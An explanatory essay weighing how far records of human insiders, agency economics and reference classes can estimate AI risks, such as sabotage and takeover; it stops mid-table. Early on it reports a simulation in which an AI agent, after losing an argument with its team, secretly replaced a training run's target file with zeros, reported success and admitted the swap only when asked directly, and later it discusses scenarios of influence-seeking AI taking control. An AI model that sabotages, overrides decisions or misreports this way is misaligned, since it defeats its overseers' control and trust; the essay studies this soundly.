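# When historical human incident data can and cannot test AI failure scenarios

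## What the argument from the human record says

People who study AI safety often work from scenarios. They describe a way an AI system could do serious harm, then ask how likely it is and how to prevent it. A common reply is the argument from the human record: an AI hazard is unlikely because human agents have never, or hardly ever, caused it. For example, Grace (2022) writes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction) that the rapid destruction of the world by a superhuman AI seems "prima facie unlikely, since no other entity has ever done that".

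Other writers apply the same reasoning to smaller and larger claims. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* holds that powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly cooperate, avoid conflict or ignore one another. The economist Robin Hanson has used the argument against stories of sudden AI takeover, and Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have formalized a version of it mathematically for systems that imitate people.

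### An agent that sabotages its employer

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed AI models in simulated workplaces and looked for serious misbehavior. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team was about to start a training run meant to remove another model's internal representations linked to introspection. In the message history the researchers wrote for the scenario, the agent had objected twice, and the project lead had then restricted its posting permissions and declared the decision final.

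The agent read this history and looked for another way to intervene. It found that the training script would load any file of target vectors (the lists of numbers that specify what to remove) left in a certain folder, without checking it against the approved file. So it left a file there that had the right shape but contained only zeros. The run finished normally and removed nothing. The agent reported a success to the team and disclosed the swap only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

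Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs, and in 8 more it interfered but told the team. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in 1 of 20 runs. Ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs, though all of them sometimes overrode the team openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates for ordinary use, because they deliberately searched for failures and tuned the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, that model's output also expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

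Developers describe the general hazard in their own risk reports. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described it as a model using its position in an organization to "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with that organization's systems or decision-making". A skeptic could reply that employees lose arguments with their managers every day, and almost none of them secretly wreck the project, though many have the access to do so. On this view, there is no reason to expect worse from an AI agent in the same job.

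### The premises and their terms

Set out in full, the skeptic's answer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents of a certain kind (here, employees with access to their employer's systems) have had many opportunities to cause the event (here, covert sabotage of a project).
2. They have never caused it, or hardly ever.
3. AI systems are agents of this kind.
4. So an AI system is unlikely to cause the event.

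To support the claim that employees hardly ever do such things, the skeptic needs an incident record, which is a collection of past harmful events with whatever investigators know of their causes and circumstances. No one keeps a good one for covert sabotage at work, but espionage is a related example. *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offenses against the United States since 1947. The case of Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco who denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network, is closer to sabotage. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists it with the better-known cases of Robert Hanssen, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. The record of employees turning on their employers is therefore short but not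 empty. A record is empty if it contains no event of the kind in question, so describing the event narrowly enough can make any record empty. For example, the description could be limited to employees who filled a file with zeros to protect a model's capacity for introspection, which perhaps no employee has ever done.

A count such as 209 means little without the exposure, which is the number of occasions when the event could have happened. Exposure for employees can be measured in employee-years. ClearanceJobs (2017), a site for people with US security clearances, put the cleared workforce at more than 3 million. If it had been 3 million throughout the 69 years from 1947 to 2015, the exposure would be about 207 million employee-years. The base rate, which is events divided by exposure in a chosen class of past cases, would then be about one known offender per million employee-years.

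That figure is crude because the workforce grew and shrank, and some of the 209 may never have held a clearance. More seriously, it covers only people whose offenses were discovered. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies personnel security to AI, argues that organizations systematically underestimate betrayal by insiders because they "mistake the absence of evidence for evidence of absence". The simulated sabotage fits this argument, since the team would have logged a successful run if the project lead had not asked the right question.

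The skeptic's conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases to which someone compares a new case. The simulated agent had protested on grounds of conscience, lost, had its permissions cut, and still held unchecked access to the run. Employees in that position probably sabotage more often than cleared staff in general, though nobody seems to have counted them. Grace uses a different class, corporations. She observes that the usual case for AI catastrophe applies to them almost unchanged, since they pursue goals, their goals differ from those of humanity, and they can do far more than any individual. Yet few people expect corporations to end the world. If the explanation is that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, then, as Grace points out, anyone making the case for AI catastrophe has to mention that difference and rely on it.

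A constraint is whatever kept people from causing the event, such as physics, lack of skill or motive, the need for helpers, or fear of punishment. An engineer who zeroed out a colleague's experiment, for example, would risk dismissal and a lawsuit. Grace remarks that even "particularly evil humans" mostly do nothing too objectionable, because it is not in their interest. She expects these incentives to control a narrower range of motives in more capable beings like advanced AI. Martin and Mercer doubt that anyone can yet hold an AI system meaningfully accountable. They add that, at least for now, AI systems are more constrained than people in one way, because most cannot easily act on physical objects, such as a server that a human saboteur could walk up to.

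Transfer means using evidence about one population, here people, to draw conclusions about another, here AI systems. It depends on the premise that AI systems are agents of the same kind as people, and security specialists already accept something like that premise. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they note that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models with privileged access "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) draws the parallel more cautiously. It compares a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with British guidance on human insiders, on the ground that a scheming AI is "somewhat analogous"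 to a human insider. The comparison exposed gaps in the safety case, which did not consider, for example, that an AI system might corrupt human employees or train malicious ones.

None of these writers concludes that the risk is small. They use the human case as a source of questions and safeguards, which requires only a loose similarity between employees and AI systems. The skeptic uses it to estimate a rate, but one in a million applies to an AI system only if whatever kept the rate that low among employees is also present in the AI system. Vetting and monitoring were part of what kept it low. Pistillo and colleagues point out that existing insider programs may not cover AI models at all, and that AI models may therefore pose a greater risk than people do.

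### Impossible, unlikely, not worth preparing for

Even if the premises hold, the conclusion is qualified by the word "unlikely", and people who use the argument tend to move from it to much stronger claims.

One of these claims is that the event is impossible. A record of people not doing something, however long, cannot establish that. Establishing it would require a barrier, such as a law of physics or a system the agent cannot access, and the argument would then depend on the barrier rather than the record. As a claim about what current models can do, it is already false for covert sabotage, since one of them did it 11 times in a simulation.

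The premises support the claim that the event is unlikely on any one occasion when an agent has the chance to cause it. Whether the event is worth preparing for depends on its probability per occasion (*p*) and four other quantities: the number of occasions in a year (*n*), the harm from one event (*h*), the fraction of that harm a precaution would prevent (*r*), and the precaution's yearly cost (*c*). The expected harm per year is *p* × *n* × *h*, so the precaution is worth its cost whenever *r* × *p* × *n* × *h* is greater than *c*.

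A hypothetical example shows how much the two claims can differ. A company has employed 1,000 engineers for twenty years, or 20,000 employee-years, without a case of sabotage. If the true rate is one case per 100,000 employee-years, which easily fits that record, and each case costs $2 million, the company should expect one case per century, or an average loss of $20,000 a year. A monitoring system that costs $1 million a year and prevents half the cases would be a waste of money. If an AI developer then sells agents that do the work of 500,000 such engineers, and the agents sabotage at exactly the human rate, as the skeptic claims, the developer should expect five cases and a loss of $10 million every year. The same $1 million system would now prevent $5 million in losses a year, even though the rate of sabotage and the empty record that supports it are unchanged.

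The espionage figures show the same pattern. Even at a rate of one known offender per million employee-years, 3 million cleared people would include about three known offenders a year, and if the cases are independent, the chance of a year with none is only about 5%. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017), the political scientist Scott Sagan says that insider threats in general are improbable on any given day but highly probable over time.

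Careful users of the argument distinguish between the two claims. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Its reviewers relied partly on the model's own record of weeks in public use without a major incident, and they would have been less confident without that record. They still asked for more analysis and experiments on several weak points. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Grace gives many reasons to doubt the case for AI catastrophe but still calls the risk a reasonable concern.

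It would be just as wrong to infer from 11 runs in 20 that deployed agents secretly ruin half their projects. Pistillo and colleagues, who want governments to act on the risk, say that misbehavior in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to deployment. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, which preceded the 2026 simulations, reported that models generally preferred ethical ways to reach their goals and turned to harmful ones when the researchers had blocked the ethical options.

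### What to check, and in what order

The argument deserves respect because anyone can string together plausible steps to a disaster, and a count of what agents did with real opportunities is a check that the storyteller does not control. But it can mislead, because the new agent may differ from the old ones in the trait that kept incidents rare. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, attributes much of people's good behavior to "Approval Reward", roughly a built-in drive to have the approval of others. He thinks that today's language models have something like it but that future, more powerful systems may not. If he is right, a long record of loyal employees is weak evidence about how an agent without that drive would behave.

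Critics complain that "AI is different" can excuse anything, so whoever claims a difference has to name it and show that it bears on the event. Four differences come up again and again:

- Optimization pressure is how hard developers select or train a system to score well on a measure, whatever the means.
- Speed is how much the system can do before a person can notice and step in.
- Scale is how many copies of the system act at once, and how many of them would fail together.
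- New capabilities are things the system can do that nobody in the human record could.

To test the argument, researchers first need to state the scenario specifically enough that a past case could count against it. They then choose a comparison class, preferably before anyone has looked at its rate, and work out how low a rate they can infer from the record, given the exposure and the chance that cases stayed hidden. Next, they ask whether the constraints that held people back would also hold the AI system back, checking optimization pressure, speed, scale and new capabilities in turn. Where researchers can put people and AI systems in the same setting, a direct comparison can replace some of this reasoning. They use the human base rate in the risk estimate last, after making any corrections needed from the earlier steps.

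## Stating the scenario so that past cases could count against it

No human or machine has ever taken control of the world away from humanity, so there are no past incidents of that event to study. The steps that might lead to it are easier to compare with the past. A scenario link is a step in a failure scenario that must happen for the harm to follow, and many links resemble things people have done, or had the chance to do, many times. To make a scenario testable, its author breaks it into links and writes down which past human cases would count for or against each one. If nobody can name such a case, the link may still be true, but anyone who relies on it needs other evidence.

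Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, identifies the assumptions behind a takeover story in which an AI system grows rapidly in power and its goals change radically along the way. He says the story requires a very large single advance, an advance that improves abilities broadly, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. He considers each of these rare in past experience, and all three together rarer still. The system's owners must also fail to notice that its goals have changed, despite testing and monitoring it heavily. He puts the probability of the whole story at "much less than one percent". Someone who disagrees can dispute a particular assumption, for example by listing technologies that did stay secret for years.

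If a harm depends on three links, its probability is P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2). Each later factor assumes that the earlier links have happened, so the comparison cases should meet the same condition. For example, the loyalty of advisers without an army is weak evidence about whether advisers who control the army will turn on the king. The assumptions in Hanson's story may also be connected, since a project that makes an unusually large advance has more reason than most to keep it secret. A critic can make almost any scenario look improbable by cutting it into very specific steps, so links should be as general as the scenario allows, such as "a crisis makes recovery harder" instead of a cyberattack on a particular power grid.

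### Christiano's scenario of delegated power

A dispute that began in 2019 shows why the links matter. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe without a surprise attack. He starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that someone can measure quickly. It can learn by trial and error how to persuade a voter, but not how to help the voter decide well. In his scenario, companies, police forces and legislatures hand more and more work to systems that optimize such measures. For a while, people notice when optimizing a measure no longer serves its purpose, and they correct the problem. Eventually the corrections become too hard for human reasoning alone and require AI as well. People may be getting richer all this time, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

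In the second part of the scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake and does not weed them out, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. At first they make themselves useful and look harmless. As AI systems come to run more of the economy, the police and the military, society reaches a point where it could not recover if many of them failed together. The influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating, probably during a war, a natural disaster or some other crisis, because they now have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate.

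In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the end state to having delegated all the world's work to 100 billion employees. People would have no other workforce to turn to, and the employees could stop any attempt to undo the arrangement.

### Hanson's reply from economics

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this fear does not fit the large, mostly economic literature on agents who serve their employers badly. In that literature, a principal delegates a task to an agent, usually for pay. An agency rent is what the agent gets beyond the minimum needed to secure the work, because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does.

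*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the example of a gold mine, which shows where an agency rent comes from. The mine yields gold worth $2,000 in a good year and $500 in a bad one. Hard work by the miner raises the chance of a good year from one third to two thirds, but the owner sees only the gold. If the effort costs the miner the equivalent of $100, an owner who could watch the miner would pay $100 for hard work and nothing for idleness. An owner who cannot watch has to offer a bonus for good years. Working hard raises the chance of earning the bonus by one third, so the bonus must be at least $300 to make up for $100 of effort. With a $300 bonus, the hard-working miner expects to earn $200, and the $100 above the cost of effort is an agency rent. The owner still gains from offering the bonus, because the expected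 profit is $1,300, compared with $1,000 from an unpaid, idle miner.

If every sum in this example doubles, the rent rises to $200 and the profit to $2,600. Hanson finds it easy to believe that rents and losses generally grow roughly in line with the size of the activity. More capable AI would then produce more for people, take more for itself and waste more, in similar proportion. As Hanson reads it, Christiano's scenario needs the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that people end up "apocalypse level worse off", and he knows of nothing in the literature to support that.

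The literature also doesn't show that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson equates with infinitely smart ones, and still yield modest rents. The miner in the example already calculates perfectly. Hanson also asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage the kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average with a smarter agent, and he suspects the child does better. He accepts that the relation between people and AI might be special in some way, but says that those who think it differs radically from the cases economists have studied need to argue for that.

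Later work gives him some support. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation*, a 2021 simulation study, limited what a principal and an agent could know and remember. The principal's payoff stayed close to the best possible in every version, whichever of the two was limited.

The phrase "all else equal" is important, though. Hanson's own list of things that make agency harder includes hidden actions, hidden information and agents who can easily coordinate. More capable AI systems could plausibly make all three problems worse, even if intelligence itself does no harm.

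### Contracts that someone can enforce

*And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (Armstrong, 2019) gives real examples of child monarchs deposed by their advisers. Edward V of England's "protector", Richard III, deposed and probably killed him, and the chief administrator of Ayutthaya removed its ten-year-old king, Athitayawong, after 36 days. A commenter objected that the list leaves out children who kept their thrones. The useful comparison is between child and adult rulers. If advisers depose both at the same rate, that is some evidence that a wide gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser does not make things worse. Armstrong's cases show only that agents sometimes take everything, because he does not give those rates.

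Armstrong's main point still holds despite the objection. Economists mostly study places with strong institutions, where agents who go too far face punishment. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position, and Armstrong does not think people can count on that. The miner in the example can only work or idle. If the miner could also steal $2,000 worth of gold, and no court would do anything about it, a $300 bonus would do little to deter the theft. Intelligence would then matter too, because a smarter miner is more likely to find a way past the guards. We can learn little about this risk from the perfectly rational agents in the standard models, because those agents have so few ways to use their intelligence.

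Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, agree that most of the principal-agent literature assumes enforceable contracts, but they think the assumption will often hold. It is plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They add that people would promptly stop using systems they could not hold to an agreement. One reader doubted this, because a deceptive system might not reveal the problem in time, and people might accept small losses in exchange for large benefits.

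### Ordinary rents and a later loss

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario needs enormous agency rents, a step that often saves trouble in such disputes. He said it does not, and compared it to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. In his scenario, AI systems would earn rents of an ordinary size, people would gain from the work, and AI systems as a group would become a rival power. People would lose out later, when the AI systems used what they had gained to shape the future or to fight over it.

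Economists do not count that later loss as an agency rent. Carlier and Davidson say rents concern matters like working or shirking. If an agent saves up wages, buys a gun and shoots the principal, the principal has lost everything, but the rent is no larger than before. Hanson misunderstood Christiano on this point, but Carlier and Davidson call his reading reasonable because parts of Christiano's text suggest that delegation itself makes people poorer in the end.

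The size of the rents still matters, because Christiano and Hanson agree that rents are what would make AI systems rich. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring tend to raise them. Competition tends to lower them, and AI systems are easy to copy, so a principal could choose among many identical agents. Small changes to an economic model can also change its answer completely. For example, if the mine owner can fine the miner $100 for a bad year and pay $200 for a good one, the miner works just as hard and the rent disappears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay may not suit AI agents, because they can fail a principal without any conflict of interest. An agent told to resolve customer tickets quickly may close them unresolved. Carlier and Davidson think that a model could replace wages with something else an AI system can use, such as computing power.

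In 2020, they found no research on rents that AI agents might extract, but some now exists. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divide a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task that raises their own score. When agents divert more capacity, useful work becomes scarcer and more valuable, so some agents return to it. This fits Hanson's view that losses would be modest. But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a shared loss that destroys the firms' income but does not affect the agents' scores. This risk makes useful work less rewarding, so agents divert still more. With one illustrative set of numbers, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central answers implied a single outcome with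 fairly low diversion. The model shows that losses need not grow smoothly with activity, but it cannot show that diversion causes disasters, because that is one of its assumptions.

AI systems must also keep their rents for the scenario to work. Grace thinks the proceeds of AI labor may go to the systems' human owners, because the systems presumably need no wages to do what they were trained to do. Hanson compares the owners to slaveholders, who took most of what enslaved people earned above subsistence. Some AI systems also shut down as soon as a task ends, which makes it hard for them to save anything.

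### Hanson's rejoinder

Carlier and Davidson also complained that, after a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they had found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Hanson maintained that such models exist and do not show huge extra rents. When a reader asked which ones, he sent links to literature searches and three papers, but the reader found that these limited the rationality of either the agent alone or both parties equally. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), written with human-AI cooperation in mind, still gives the principal the true picture of the world and the agent a possibly mistaken one.

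In the comments, Hanson said that he had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents and had only said where the burden of argument lies. He also dismissed the criticisms as generic, saying that thousands of critics complain that economic models draw conclusions that depend on unproven assumptions, and that anyone can say this of any theory in any field. Carlier replied that new agency models could be very informative, but that the existing ones describe other situations.

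Hanson is right that "the models make assumptions" is not a sufficient objection. To make a useful one, a critic has to name an assumption and show that the conclusion changes without it. Armstrong does this with the example of the miner who has a chance to steal. The point about later losses, which the models leave out by definition, also meets this standard. The complaint about weak principals is less convincing because it leaves open whether a better model would support Hanson, and the results of the 2021 simulation slightly favor him.

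Most models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it would be easy to write a model without this assumption. For example, a principal might reward an agent for lowering carbon dioxide emissions, unaware that one way to do so is a chemical reaction that kills everyone. Economists rarely model such cases because the result follows so directly. Hanson also had a good answer to this argument. In *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that real principals are already unaware of plenty, so anyone who expects unawareness to cause a catastrophe must explain why AI would be so different. Carlier conceded that the break with past experience counts against the scenario in which a single AI system's harmful plan surprises its designers, although a sudden, massive gap in intelligence would explain the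 break.

The agency literature therefore tests the middle of Christiano's scenario fairly well. Agents whose work is hard to check often gain at the principal's expense, though usually by a modest amount, and nothing yet suggests that intelligence alone makes this ruinous. The literature does not cover the end of the scenario, where agents who already hold great power decide what to do with it. Anyone who thinks this ending is likely has to argue for it with evidence from outside economics, such as political history or the behavior of AI systems.

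### The same test with corporations

Grace's comparison with corporations is also more useful when split into links. The first three links are traits that corporations share with the feared AI systems: goals, a mismatch between those goals and human goals, and abilities beyond any individual's. The fourth is that agents with these traits therefore take control of the future. Grace notes that corporations do seek power, but that people have more or less been able to control the resulting problems. The corporate record therefore counts against the claim that the fourth link follows from the first three.

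Any explanation for why corporations have not taken over adds a condition to the AI scenario. Grace mentions that their human staff may restrain them, or that they may not be smart or coherent enough. If the staff are the explanation, the scenario requires organizations that can run without people who might refuse orders or report abuses. No past corporation has met that condition, so the corporate record cannot test the scenario.

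Past cases still offer some evidence about how influence-seeking spreads. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats the selection of AI agents that neglect human welfare as not fundamentally different from how business already rewards empire building and rent extraction. By contrast, Carlier and Davidson cite researcher Ben Garfinkel's observation that societies have relied on more and more measures and optimized them ever harder since the industrial revolution, while life kept getting better.

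The table applies the method to Christiano's scenario and lists the kinds of cases to look for. Only some of these kinds have been counted.

| Scenario link | Past cases that would count for it | Past cases that would count against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People delegate work they cannot fully check | Owners who hire managers; rulers who appoint ministers | Principals who keep a task because they cannot check an agent | Well supported |
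| AI systems pursue a measure, or their own influence, at people's expense | Police who reduce reported crime without preventing it; managers who build empires | Heavier use of measures since the industrial revolution while life improved | Supported for single organizations, but not for harm to whole societies |
| AI systems gain agency rents | Agents who earn extra because monitoring is poor | Agents whose rents disappear because of competition or fines | Tested by the agency literature: modest rents are plausible, but their size is uncertain |
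| AI systems keep their gains and build on them | Ministers and managers who turned a position into lasting power | Enslaved workers whose owners took most of their earnings | Depends on law and ownership, which agency models take as given |
| People fail to correct the systems in time | Regents whom nobody could dismiss | Corporations that people have kept under control | Mixed; most agency models assume enforcement |
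| AI systems use their power against people, who cannot recover | Protectors who deposed child rulers | Protectors with the same opportunity who stayed loyal | Beyond the agency literature; political history can test betrayal, but not a permanent loss of control by all of humanity |

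## Choosing the comparison class

Even a clearly stated link can be tested against several sets of past cases. Suppose the link is that advisers with real power turn on the ruler they serve. A researcher could count the protectors of child monarchs, all regents, all government ministers, or only generals who commanded the army. These groups probably betrayed their rulers at very different rates, and an AI system that advises a government resembles each of them in some way.

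### One case, many rates

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in 1866, partly with insurers in mind. An insurer who wants to know one man's chance of dying this year has to look at similar men. Nobody matches him in every respect, so the insurer drops one attribute after another from the comparison until there are enough men to count, and each attribute dropped makes the class less like him.

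Venn's harder example has two classes that only partly overlap. Suppose that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira get worse, and that nine in ten people with consumption who move there get better. A doctor advising John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, would give opposite advice depending on which statistic he used. Venn would have gone by the state of Smith's lungs, which probably matters more to his health than his birthplace does. But he admitted that this choice relies on knowledge about health that the two statistics don't provide.

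*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a similar puzzle about a rodeo. Only 10 of the 1,000 attendees paid. Ten attendees were Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three were Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout there. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we treat him as an attendee, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian.

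The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought that the only way to resolve such a conflict was to learn more about the cases that belong to both classes. In this puzzle, the totals provide that information. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a Scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout, so he paid. With AI, there are usually no cases that belong to both classes. Researchers can count employees who lost a dispute with their managers, and they can count software that runs in thousands of copies, but until recently no employee was also software of that kind.

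Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem remains even if we treat a probability as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency, because any account of probability that gives useful guidance faces some version of it. He suggests treating every probability as conditional, so that we speak of Alfred's chance given that he is a Scout, and never of his chance on its own. The three figures then no longer contradict each other, but Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which one to act on.

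The problem shrinks when there are many predictions to check. Suppose one model estimates a 1% crash risk for each of 10,000 car trips, and another estimates 3%. They predict about 100 and 300 crashes, so a count of the actual crashes will discredit at least one of them. Roth and Tolbert prove more generally that two models that often disagree substantially cannot both keep matching the data, because researchers can test them on the cases where they disagree. They stress that this result does not help with a single prediction. It therefore helps with frequent harms, such as crashes or minor misconduct by AI agents, but not with a takeover that could happen only once.

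### Six classes for superhuman AI

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made the most thorough attempt to find comparison classes for such an event. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) He wanted a prior, a starting probability that other arguments can raise or lower. He estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and the share of the resources now available to humans that it would come to control. AI control of those resources need not be a disaster, since people might gain from handing it over.

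He gave the most weight to the arrival of a newly capable species, such as humans. People often use this analogy, and most arguments about dangerous AI concern intelligence in general, so they should also hold for intelligent animals. But species die out through hunting, disease and loss of habitat, and AI might threaten people in other ways.

The next comparison class was known threats to human survival, such as asteroids, supernovas, nuclear war and engineered diseases. These indicate how hard it is to kill everyone by any means. But unlike an asteroid, an AI system with goals might pursue survivors. There is also a selection effect, because people can only study this question on a planet where natural disasters have not wiped them out.

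The other four classes got much less weight:

- Governments and corporations are arguably more intelligent than any individual, but they consist of people, so it is hard to separate their resources from everyone else's.
- Superhuman AI obviously belongs among major inventions. However, Freitas-Groff had to guess which past inventions would have looked threatening at the time, and since none caused extinction, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption.
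- Existing AI systems seem a natural choice, but they had killed so few people that no statistical curve fitted the data.
- For product defects such as car recalls, there is plenty of data, but a recall is very far from a catastrophe.

The table gives his figures for the first 50 years.

| Class | Extinction: range | Extinction: weighted average | Share of resources controlled: range |
|---|---|---|---|
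| Newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | Near 0 to 50% |
| Known threats to human survival | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | No estimate |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | No estimate | 4.7% to 50% |
| Past inventions | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 1.25% to 17.8% (chance of transforming the world) |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.104% | 0.072% | 34% to 69% |
| Product defects (any serious defect) | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | No estimate |

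Different ways of combining and interpreting the classes gave estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Estimates of the share of current human resources under AI control ranged from 5% to 60%.

The first two rows show how much the estimate depends on the choice of comparison class. Someone who compares AI with a new species starts from a 6.69% chance of extinction, while someone who compares it with asteroids and supernovas starts from 0.0054%, which is about 1,200 times lower. Both use base rates, but they disagree about whether AI will act on goals of its own, and counts of asteroids or past extinctions can't settle that.

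The same facts can yield very different rates, depending on the comparison class. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, the rate is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has wiped out another species. The rate falls to 6.25% when averaged over the eight great ape species, and to 0.11% when averaged over about 450 primate species. His ten-year estimate from past inventions also varies. It is 4.5% if he counts broad categories of threatening invention and 0.5% if he counts each invention separately, because the longer list contains more cases in which nothing terrible happened.

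The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. Across all the classes, the ordinary weighted average for extinction within 50 years is 3.75%. The geometric mean, which gives very small estimates more influence, is 0.03%.

Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep proposing new classes that favor its view. Freitas-Groff agrees that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", but he still finds the exercise informative. Some classes are more plausible than others, and a reader can see which ones a given conclusion requires. For example, only the megafauna figures produce an extinction risk above about 50%, so very high estimates seem to depend on a selective choice of class. Very low estimates do too. Grace is right that no entity has ever destroyed the world, but humans have driven many other species extinct.

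Freitas-Groff himself treats the classes as only a starting point. In a comment on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he said his final probabilities were all higher than these priors.

### The case for having no class at all

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, rejects the use of comparison classes to estimate the probability of AI extinction. They place predictions on a spectrum according to how closely the process behind the new event resembles the one behind past events. Coin tosses are at one end, where past experience is a highly reliable guide. Estimates for car accidents might vary by about 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Geopolitical events are harder because it is less clear which past events are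 comparable. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

Narayanan and Kapoor put AI extinction well beyond these. In their view, the main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and we can't learn either from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that without a comparison class or a theory, a forecaster can only guess.

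They do not object to such guesses as an academic exercise but do not want governments to rely on them. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess does not provide one. They think governments should instead choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

Some forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, using phrases like "very unlikely" that different readers take to mean very different things. Governments also have to plan for nuclear war, although only one war has involved nuclear weapons. Changes in an estimate can be informative even when its level is doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by February 11, 2022, thirteen days before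 it happened.

The Ukraine example does not fully answer the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. The first two points are stronger. Numbers make disagreements visible, and a policymaker learns more from a number and the reasoning behind it than from an adjective.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to claims that AI is safe. If no class of past events bears on human extinction from AI, a skeptic cannot reject the extinction of mammoths as evidence of danger and then cite well-behaved corporations as evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor are not always consistent about this. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and a reader asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

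A footnote in the essay gives a partial answer, which is that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom, so they have to justify their high estimates. This may be a good rule for politics, but it only determines who has to make the case for a law. It doesn't help us estimate the probability of a disaster.

Their objection is also much weaker for single links than for extinction as a whole. They think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful, because such events are not unique and forecasters can build a track record.

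### How forecasters have done on AI

Forecasters' track records might show whose choice of comparison class to trust. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular threats and others superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Superforecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it. As Narayanan and Kapoor report, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them saying 0.25% or less and another quarter saying 12% or more.

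Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though participants were rewarded for good arguments.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the organizers scored the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

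| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
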